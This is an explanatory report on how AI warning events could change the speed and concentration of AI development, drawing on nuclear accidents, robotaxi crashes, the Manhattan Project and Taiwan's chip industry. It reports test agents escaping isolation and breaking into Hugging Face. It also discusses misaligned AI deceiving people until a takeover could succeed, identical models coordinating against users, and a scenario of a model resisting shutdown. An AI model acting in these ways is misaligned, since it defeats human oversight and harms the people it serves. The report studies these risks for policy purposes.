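# How AI disasters and warning events could change the speed and concentration of AI development

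## Warning events, takeoff speed and polarity

A warning event is an incident, discovery or near miss that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually call it a "warning shot". One occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the break-in to illustrate how more capable systems might escape human control.

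After a warning event, a government may restrict the leading AI companies or take them over, and a company may stop training a model. Such responses affect takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and polarity, which is how many actors hold the most capable AI. Discussions of AI risk often treat both as background conditions.

### Four sources of risk

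AI catastrophes could begin in several ways. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group them by the kind of failure involved, since each kind calls for different precautions:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might, for example, give confident answers that survive human checking even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.
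- Accident (Shah and colleagues say "mistake"): the system does harm that neither it nor its developers foresaw. An agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural pressure: the harm comes from the situation among several actors, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. Two companies that each cut safety testing for fear the other will release first are in this position.

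The groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Public reaction may depend more on what people believe caused an event than on the actual cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for an event to lead to effective action, including that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily fail to meet that condition, because investigators might never establish that the pathogen's maker had help from a model.

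### Takeoff speed and polarity

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, define takeoff speed by the time between the first AI of near-human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. CeSIA's AI safety textbook distinguishes takeoff speed from "timelines", which concern when advanced AI arrives at all. If human-level AI appeared in 2030, the takeoff would be fast if vastly superhuman AI followed within months, and slow if it followed in 2045.

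The usual mechanism for a fast takeoff is AI that does AI research. Better systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues describe whether this loop speeds up or slows down with a number *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all of the work. If *r* is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Estimates from past AI progress put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

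That condition is far from certain. The estimates rest on little data, and Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months could all slow the pace. Outside events could affect takeoff speed through these same constraints. A war that interrupted the supply of chips would reduce the computing power available, and a rule requiring a person to approve each step of automated research would add a slow task to a fast process.

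The world would be unipolar if one state merged its AI companies into a national project and stayed well ahead of everyone else, and multipolar if several companies in two or three countries kept overtaking one another. Speed and polarity tend to go together. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to be multipolar, because developers would license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up. But a takeoff could also be slow and unipolar if a state monopoly moved cautiously for twenty years.

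### From the takeoff to the danger

Arguments about which AI danger is greatest often start by assuming a particular takeoff speed and polarity. In a fast unipolar takeoff, the argument goes, misalignment is the main danger because a single project has little time to find a flaw in its system and nobody else has a system strong enough to contain it. Misuse is the main danger in a slow multipolar takeoff, because developers have time to correct their systems while dangerous abilities spread to many people, some of them malicious.

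Assumptions about takeoff speed and polarity affect what people plan to do. *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff*, a 2021 forum post, describes how its writer had believed for years in a fast takeoff and a unipolar world, and had known what to work on in that case. The writer was now half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, had much less idea what to do, and worried most about a race to the bottom between competitors. The Centre for Future Generations likewise built five scenarios to clarify how different assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different policy problems.

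The clearest published case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building superhuman AI soon would probably cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios and rates four dangers in each. In the first, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and then halt it. In the second, the US government races for control of AI worldwide. The third, called "light-touch", resembles the present, with private companies and few rules. In the fourth, states keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other.

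| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of bad values or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are judgments, and they support only half of the usual pattern. Moving from many companies to one national project reduces the risk of misuse from high to low, but the risk of loss of control, which misalignment would lead to, is high in both cases. On this view, spreading development across companies does not reduce the risk from misalignment, at least while the companies race.

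Barnett and Scher sketch how one of the four worlds could turn into another. They doubt that the light-touch world can last, since they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same four trajectories and calls the halt the most viable way to avoid catastrophe. The dangers in the table's columns could also cause a shift between worlds. For example, an engineered epidemic in a light-touch world would be a misuse disaster, and it might also lead governments to abandon the light-touch approach.

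### From the danger back to the takeoff

Here the causation runs in reverse, from warning events to takeoff speed and polarity. An event changes what governments, companies, investors or the public do, and their actions can slow AI development, speed it up, concentrate it among fewer leading actors or spread it among more.

People most often expect a warning event to slow AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that failures in complex technical systems can undermine "social license", the public's willingness to let an industry operate. It is just as easy to imagine a warning event speeding development up. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a pandemic caused with AI's help would become a reason to adopt more AI for vaccine work and for screening synthetic DNA orders, and that a striking military use of AI would make other armed forces want the same. A warning may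 also speed up a race if each side trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's, according to a formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

A disaster would concentrate AI development if a government responded by taking control of the leading companies. A less discussed possibility is that a disaster could disperse development if it affected only the leading company. For instance, the leader might have to withdraw its best model while competitors keep working and close the gap.

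Speed and polarity can vary independently, and one event can change both. If the leading developer withdraws, frontier development slows and becomes less concentrated. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare ways to limit how fast automated AI research scales up, but warn that a government could abuse badly designed limits to slow every company except a favored one. Reformers could then unintentionally slow most of the industry and concentrate the remaining development in one company.

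### Which warnings arrive

Takeoff speed, in turn, affects what warnings people get. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems are in wide use for years, and their small failures come first. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* says a main reason to think slow takeoffs are safer is that engineers can experiment with these weaker systems before any system could cause a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues warn that if automated research accelerates progress, people will have very little calendar time to notice and react to a problem. A small failure might then occur in the same month as a large one.

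More warnings would not necessarily cause more alarm. The forum post's author thinks it more plausible that gradual adoption would make safety concerns look alarmist, since every year without a catastrophe seems to count against them. Two of the conditions in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also conflict here. An event has to come early enough for people to act on it, which is more likely in a slow takeoff, but also suddenly enough for the public to experience it as a moment, which is less likely. Police forces dropped tear gas from drones in 2018 and again in 2024, and each time there was regional outrage but no lasting response.

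People disagree about whether slow AI progress would give any warning of misalignment. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a GPT-3-era online exchange, one participant argued that we should expect warnings unless abilities jump suddenly, because AI systems would deceive people over small things before large ones, as humans do. Another answered that warnings could be absent even without a jump. The abilities to seize power, deceive people, and judge whether an attempt to seize power would succeed could all grow gradually. If deception and judgment mature first, a misaligned system will not try to seize power until it can win, so the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. The reply was that a system might still trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, which would be warning enough. But the company would then probably shut the system down, so a system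 with long-term aims would have reason to avoid that too.

In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents that were nowhere near able to seize power did something plainly forbidden, and people found out, much as those optimistic about warnings had predicted. Because the agents were after private information, the case is weaker evidence about how a system with larger aims and the patience to wait would behave.

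The exchange was mainly about a different variable, the similarity between AI systems. Training a leading model costs far more than running copies of it, so most users may end up with copies or near-copies of a few models. Those systems would share any hidden misalignment and could coordinate easily. They might all turn on their users at once or not at all, leaving no early, isolated failure to learn from. Critics objected that systems built on the same algorithms still get different additional training for different jobs, so their aims could differ. They also thought similarity would mostly remove one kind of warning, in which an honest AI exposes a dishonest one. A clumsy system could still get caught, and researchers could still demonstrate the problem in a laboratory.

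AI systems can be very similar even in a multipolar market. If ten companies run near-copies of one model, they share a single point of failure, much as a single project would.

Some of the disagreement was over the definition of "warning shot". One participant had assumed that it required deaths or millions of dollars in losses, because it has to alert people who ignore less dramatic evidence. Another counted anything that could create a consensus among experts, including a problem that developers catch during training. The broader definition includes many more events, but they are weaker warnings.

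### The loop

The two arrows form a feedback loop. The takeoff affects which warnings occur, people respond to the warnings, and their responses alter the rest of the takeoff.

The loop's behavior depends on how people respond to warnings. If warnings lead people to slow down, a takeoff that starts slowly tends to stay slow, because it keeps producing small failures and each one brings more caution. A takeoff that starts fast produces few warnings, so people do little to slow it. If warnings make governments race, a slow takeoff may not stay slow, because the early incidents themselves speed it up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that rapid progress will also push decision-makers into hasty measures, such as restrictions too broad to enforce, though it could instead galvanize reform.

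Economists call a quantity exogenous if a model takes it as given, and endogenous if other parts of the model can change it. In a farmer's budget that takes rainfall from a weather table, rainfall is exogenous and the harvest is endogenous, since the harvest depends on the rain and on how much the farmer plants. The usual ranking of AI dangers treats the takeoff as exogenous.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw the difficulty with that. They thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because early work matters most in that scenario. But they called it a mistake to assume one when choosing a strategy, "precisely because our decisions may affect the probability of a fast takeoff." Even publicity could raise that probability, since too much talk about the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it. Their argument concerned deliberate choices by people worried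 about AI, but it applies equally to choices that a disaster forces on a government.

Some scenario writers already include discoveries of danger that change the course of the takeoff. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, a fictional company called OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes what could follow if the model resists being shut down.

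### Measuring the pace

Judging whether a response comes in time requires a measure of how fast AI is advancing. A common measure is the time horizon, which the testing organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave AI systems the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself runs.

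METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The faster horizons double, the more they grow during the response lag, the time between a warning event and a measure that changes what developers do. If the lag is one year, horizons roughly triple at a seven-month doubling time and would grow about elevenfold if the doubling time were half as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

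Such multiples are a rough guide. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

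## How accidents changed nuclear power and robotaxis

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of disasters affecting the pace of a technology. Its three famous accidents each happened while utilities and governments were deciding how many more reactors to build. Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are a smaller and more recent case, but their accidents also affected how many companies stayed in the field.

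### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, a water pump stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and a relief valve stuck open. The control panel did not show the valve's position, so the operators, unaware that cooling water was escaping, shut off the remaining pumps. About half of the reactor core melted, but very little radiation got out. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) puts the dose to people within 16 kilometers at about 0.08 millisieverts, compared with roughly 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

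The Chernobyl accident, on April 26, 1986, was far worse. Operators in Soviet Ukraine were running a test at low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. In that type of reactor, the chain reaction speeds up when the cooling water boils. Explosions blew the reactor open, and a fire burned for ten days, spreading contamination across much of Europe. The explosions killed two people, and high radiation doses killed 56 more. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 further deaths among the clean-up workers.

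On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the power supply to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. A 14-meter tsunami then went over the plant's 5.7-meter defenses and washed away the backup generators. Three reactors melted down, releasing roughly 8 to 31% as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Nobody had died of radiation sickness from the accident when Csereklyei wrote.

### Were American orders already falling?

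American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for their retreat from nuclear power. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, they ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, 4 in 1975, 2 in 1978, and none from 1979 to 2003. They had also canceled 53 reactors before 1979, out of 124 cancellations in the period the review covers.

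In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Nate Hultman blame nuclear power's troubles mostly on economic causes. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil shock to around 3% afterward. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes a decade to build and earns nothing until it is finished. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, so investors began to carry risks that utilities had passed on to customers.

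Utilities' decisions at the time support this account. In the second half of 1974, they put off about half of all nuclear projects, citing their finances and lower demand forecasts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Virginia Power began canceling four reactors in 1977 because it doubted it would need them.

The accident had a clearer effect on reactors that were already under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control-room design, and builders had to change half-finished plants. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Citing that study, Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost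 2.8 times as much as those finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Not all of that gap comes from the accident. The reactors still unfinished in 1979 were the ones that had started late or gone slowly, and costs were already climbing. The Cato Institute notes that costs rose 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 on and finished before the accident. Lovering and colleagues also use "overnight cost", the price of a reactor if it could be built in a single night, which leaves out interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) call this measure incomplete and misleading in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. Adding interest would make long delays look even more expensive, whatever caused them.

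Reactor orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause the collapse. But it probably led to the cancellation of some reactors that a healthier industry would have completed, and it made a recovery in orders less likely.

### Measuring the effect across countries

Csereklyei tried to isolate the effect of accidents with data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The outcome was the capacity of the reactors each country started building each year. The equation controlled for the previous year's construction, energy use and lasting differences between countries. Because an accident might matter for two years in one country and twenty in another, Csereklyei ran 30,504 versions of the equation for each country, varying how long the accidents' effects lasted, and kept the version that fitted best.

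Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on nuclear construction worldwide, though it had a strong one in the United States. Chernobyl had a large negative effect. Its coefficient of −0.82 implies that construction fell by about 56%, since the equation uses logarithms, or by about 42% after allowing for a general downward trend over time. Csereklyei instead reads the coefficient as meaning that there would have been 82% more construction per year without the accident.

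Neither percentage is very reliable. In most countries and years nobody started a reactor, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure because zero has no logarithm. Adding one kilowatt to the same data in kilowatts would have produced a different percentage. Choosing the best-fitting duration also makes it easier to find an effect, and it gave some odd results, such as a minor Swiss accident in 1969 having a lasting influence on reactor building in China. The estimate for France is also negative, but France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and had little need for more.

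The geographical pattern is more believable. Chernobyl's effect lasted to the end of the data in Belgium and Germany, wore off by 1995 in China and by 2005 in South Korea, and never appeared in Japan.

A second estimate comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), which compared growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It found that each country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the accident. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year in the 15 democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, and at most 0.3 in the other countries.

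The number of operating reactors is a poor measure of how people responded to accidents, because a reactor starts up many years after someone orders it. Makarin and colleagues point out that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped growing after Chernobyl, but utilities had in effect set the fleet's maximum size twelve years before Chernobyl. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey notes. The fleet grew from 69 reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990 as builders finished the older orders, and then it stopped growing because none were left.

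The physicist Frank von Hippel, quoted in Green's *Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima kill nuclear power?*, observed that about 20 new reactors a year came online worldwide in the 15 years before Chernobyl and only four a year five years after it. Chernobyl may not explain the whole drop. Reactors take years to build, so builders would have started many of those due in 1991 before the accident, and construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. Von Hippel also considers Chernobyl only one of several causes.

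Taken together, the two studies make it likely that Chernobyl slowed reactor building, above all in Europe. They cannot establish by how much.

Makarin and colleagues explain more about how an accident turns into policy. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power, especially on close votes. This difference did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear energy, but not against other threats to health. Coal and oil interests had opposed reactors since the 1950s, and the accident made it easier for them to win the argument. A warning event in AI could likewise help groups that already want to slow the technology for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

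### Decisions that lasted and decisions that did not

Governments responded in very different ways, and several of them later changed course.

| Country | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out reactors by 2010 | About two-thirds of its plants still ran at the end of 2010 |
| Italy | Voted in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed its four plants | Banned new plants |
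| Finland | Halted new construction | Began building a new reactor in 2005 |
| Germany | Shut its oldest reactors at once after Fukushima and passed a law to close the rest | Closed the last ones in April 2023 |
| Japan | Had no reactor running by September 2013 | Began restarting reactors under new rules in August 2015 |
| China | Stopped approving new plants after Fukushima | Resumed approvals in October 2012 |

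Csereklyei found no relation between how long a country's response to Chernobyl lasted and how far its capital was from the accident. Domestic politics explains more than distance does. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chernobyl made nuclear power politically illegitimate in Italy. The Swedish government called its referendum partly for short-term electoral reasons and then let utilities load fuel into new plants.

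People blame Fukushima, like Three Mile Island, for a decline that had already begun. Companies had applied for licenses for more than 30 American reactors in 2008 and 2009. Peter Bradford, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom Green also quotes, says that companies had dropped two-thirds of those plans before the tsunami. The accident more clearly changed policy in Germany, where the government decided to close reactors whose lives it had recently extended.

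### Two conventions in five months

Chernobyl led to international law unusually quickly. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident and the other on helping each other respond. After Fukushima, which was also rated 7, the highest level on the international scale, they agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

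The Option Space, a newsletter that examines past disasters as precedents for AI, attributes the speed of the international response to Chernobyl in 1986 to conditions that existed before the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference organized by its Cold War rivals. The harm had also crossed borders, and the cause was clear. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation on April 28, and Moscow admitted to the accident only after Sweden pressed it. The delay exposed an obvious gap in the law, since no treaty required a country to warn its neighbors.

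By 2011 the conventions had closed that gap. Most of the damage from Fukushima was inside Japan, and the remaining proposals were harder to accept because they would have given outsiders more say over how countries run their own reactors. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to bring old plants closer to modern safety standards, but in 2015 governments reduced it to a declaration without legal force.

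The 1986 conventions were also fairly undemanding, since a country could comply with both and keep building the same reactors in the same way. The first treaty with general duties on reactor safety came in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. If the response lag ends only when a rule changes what builders do, it was longer than the five months between the accident and the conventions.

Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but in December 1979 the American nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and lets them compare results. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association on the same model. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which has inspectors, lawyers and every major power as a member. After an AI disaster, even a duty to notify other countries of accidents would therefore probably take longer to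 establish than it did in nuclear power.

### What replaced the missing reactors

Coal and gas mostly replaced the power that unbuilt reactors would have supplied. Utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues estimate that reactors in democracies became almost four years older on average, relative to those elsewhere, and older reactors have more accidents. The slowdown in construction therefore delayed the switch to safer designs. Newer reactors should suffer core damage 3 to 60 times per 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 times for the older generation.

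To estimate the harm to health, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze near nuclear plants from 2001 to 2020. The air in nearby cities became cleaner after a plant opened, and from this they calculated that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They also calculated that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer plants over 38 years, which amounts to about 318 million lost years of life. If each person who died early lost ten years, that would be about 32 million deaths.

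The total is almost certainly too high. It assumes that growth would have continued at its earlier rate for nearly four decades. It also includes 141 million years of life lost in the United States because 173 plants were not built, although American utilities had ordered none since 1978. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) considers the pollution index behind the total somewhat high, but accepts that the lost reactors led to many more deaths than the accident itself. That seems right, since even a hundredth of the estimate would be 3 million years of life, far more than a few thousand radiation deaths could add up to.

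Germany is a more direct comparison because it closed reactors that were already running. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the closures after Fukushima cost 3 to 8 billion euros a year, largely from air pollution.

### Reactors and AI models

An AI developer could face the same problem with old equipment. If a government responded to an incident by blocking new models, people would keep using existing ones, including any with flaws that a newer model would have fixed. The comparison holds only if newer models are safer. Reactor designers could show that their newer designs were safer, but a more capable AI model may be more dangerous than the one it replaces.

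Construction time is a larger difference. American reactors took about seven years to build in 1970 and twelve by the end of the decade, so a rule that changed midway could ruin a project on which a utility had already spent billions. The longest AI training runs take months, so a developer could adapt to a new rule with its next model and lose much less. Opponents of reactors also had years to protest, sue and lobby during construction, whereas opponents of an AI model may not hear of it until its release.

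Nuclear power was also easy to give up. Coal could supply the same electricity, and Italy did not fall behind France militarily by closing four power plants. Governments that expect AI to decide economic and military competition will find it harder to give up. The nuclear industry was also already losing customers when the Three Mile Island accident happened, while demand for AI is growing quickly. A single accident would therefore probably slow AI less than the history of reactors suggests.

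Nuclear power may be a better guide to where AI development goes. After Chernobyl, reactor construction nearly stopped in most of the West but continued in East Asia. In 2024, Makarin and colleagues contrasted new Chinese reactors that took four to six years to build with American ones that took decades. The countries that led nuclear power in 1985 had lost much of their ability to build reactors. If an AI disaster alarmed voters in democracies more than it alarmed other governments, the lead in AI could shift in the same way, though Japan and South Korea kept building reactors as democracies.

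AI harm is also often harder to detect and trace than radiation. Instruments in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl within two days, and investigators could trace it to a single country. Investigators of an AI-assisted pandemic might have no similar evidence of where it came from.

### Uber and Cruise

Robotaxis are closer to AI models in several ways. The product is largely software, a few well-funded companies lead the field, and a company can change all of its cars with one update.

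On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber immediately stopped all testing, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their own tests.

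Arizona did not suspend any other company. In December 2018 Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, launched a paid ride service in the Phoenix suburbs, near where Herzberg died. Uber put a few self-driving cars back on the road in Pittsburgh that same month.

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), was in a stronger position before its accident. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

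California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said the company had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed that, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

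### Accident or money?

Both companies eventually left the business, but not right away. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, almost three years after the crash. In between, investors including Toyota and SoftBank had put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so they evidently did not think the crash had ruined it. By the time of the sale, the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's ridership and the company was cutting everything that lost money. The crash set Uber back nine months and badly damaged its reputation, but a shortage of cash better explains its exit.

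GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the San Francisco crash, citing the time and money still needed and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Even before the crash, Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022 without any such accident, so financial problems alone could end a robotaxi company.

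Cruise's financial problems, though, are hard to separate from the accident. The suspension took away its revenue and kept it off the road while Waymo expanded, so the crash helped create the competition that GM later gave as a reason to quit. Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 150,000 by that October, when it also raised $5.6 billion. Without the crash, GM might still have quit, but probably later and with Cruise less far behind Waymo.

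The United States thus went from two leading robotaxi companies to one. The technology hardly slowed, since passengers in San Francisco who could no longer call a Cruise could call a Waymo. In Europe, by contrast, an accident at one Soviet plant damaged the reputation of every reactor builder. The outcomes differed partly because California had issued a separate permit to each company and could withdraw one of them in 22 days, while voters in Italy could only choose for or against nuclear power as a whole.

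An AI incident could follow either course. If people blame one company's negligence, and a regulator can act against that company alone, its competitors will gain. If people blame the technology, the whole industry will suffer. Blaming the technology would be more accurate if the leading models share their methods and faults. Waymo could point to its own cars' record on the same streets, but a clean record would be a weaker defense for an AI company, because a model that has not yet tried to deceive anyone can still be misaligned.

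GM could also give up on robotaxis because it had cars to sell. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has little business apart from its models, so it would have much stronger reasons to resume after a suspension. Waymo soon had competitors again, as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox both began carrying passengers in 2025, less than two years after Cruise stopped.

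## Great-power war: the Manhattan Project and a conflict over Taiwan

War led to the creation of nuclear power, though accidents later mostly slowed it. Physicists in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942 as a step toward an atomic bomb, which the United States hoped to build before Germany did. A war over Taiwan could instead slow AI development, because most of the chips AI runs on are made there.

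### From university physics to a state project

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms can split. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might use the discovery to make a bomb. Roosevelt formed an advisory committee on uranium in response, as Info Nexus' *How the Manhattan Project Built the First Atomic Bomb* recounts. For most of the next three years, physicists at Columbia, Chicago, Berkeley and other universities worked on separate parts of the problem.

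On August 13, 1942, the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which Arcadia Publishing's *The Manhattan Project* treats as the change from scattered research to a coordinated national program. General Leslie Groves took command on September 23. The first test explosion was on July 16, 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. If Einstein's letter counts as the warning event, the US took about three years to make this large commitment, slightly longer than the Army then took to produce a working bomb.

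At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and it had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. Most of the money went into factories. The American B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The project also absorbed Britain's own bomb program.

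Germany never came close to a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* that Americans knew well before the Trinity test that Germany had no idea it was in a race. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but work continued with Japan as the new target.

### Four years of monopoly

Progress slowed once the war ended. Project employment records in the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) show that more than 10,000 people left in September 1945 and that staff numbers kept falling until late 1946, while Congress argued over who should control the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave control of it to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also made the government the owner of nearly all fissile material in the country and restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets so tightly that it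 cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the American test. Stalin had made the Soviet program an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on the American design. Britain built a bomb without American help and tested it in 1952.

The war almost certainly sped up the development of the atomic bomb. In peacetime, no university or company would have spent $2 billion on factories for a weapon that might not work, and the workforce began to shrink almost as soon as the fighting stopped. Some country would probably have built a bomb eventually, because physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, but it might have taken many more years. The war also temporarily concentrated the work in a single Allied project, which gave the United States a monopoly.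 American use of the bomb then gave other governments a strong reason to end that monopoly.

A wartime AI monopoly might be even shorter, since leading Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, according to Lawfare. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* objects to comparing a lead in AI with the brief American lead in nuclear weapons, because the United States made its bombs in its own factories, while its AI companies depend on foreign ones.

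### What Taiwan makes

Taiwan makes about 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes that figure from a 2021 study, so the current share is probably somewhat lower. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips for Nvidia and other designers. TSMC also does about 90% of the world's advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory to make a working AI chip.

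Chip production outside Taiwan is growing. TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made chips with its 4-nanometer process since late 2024 (smaller numbers mean newer processes), and the company has committed $265 billion to the state. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below once the company has built everything it has announced there. A second Arizona plant should begin 3-nanometer production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call. But TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad.

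Packaging is an easily overlooked weakness in American chip production. TrendForce reported that TSMC shipped its first Arizona-made chips for Nvidia, Apple and AMD to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has since sought permits for a packaging plant in Arizona, according to SemiWiki. Until such plants are running, a war could leave American factories making processors without enough capacity to package them into AI chips.

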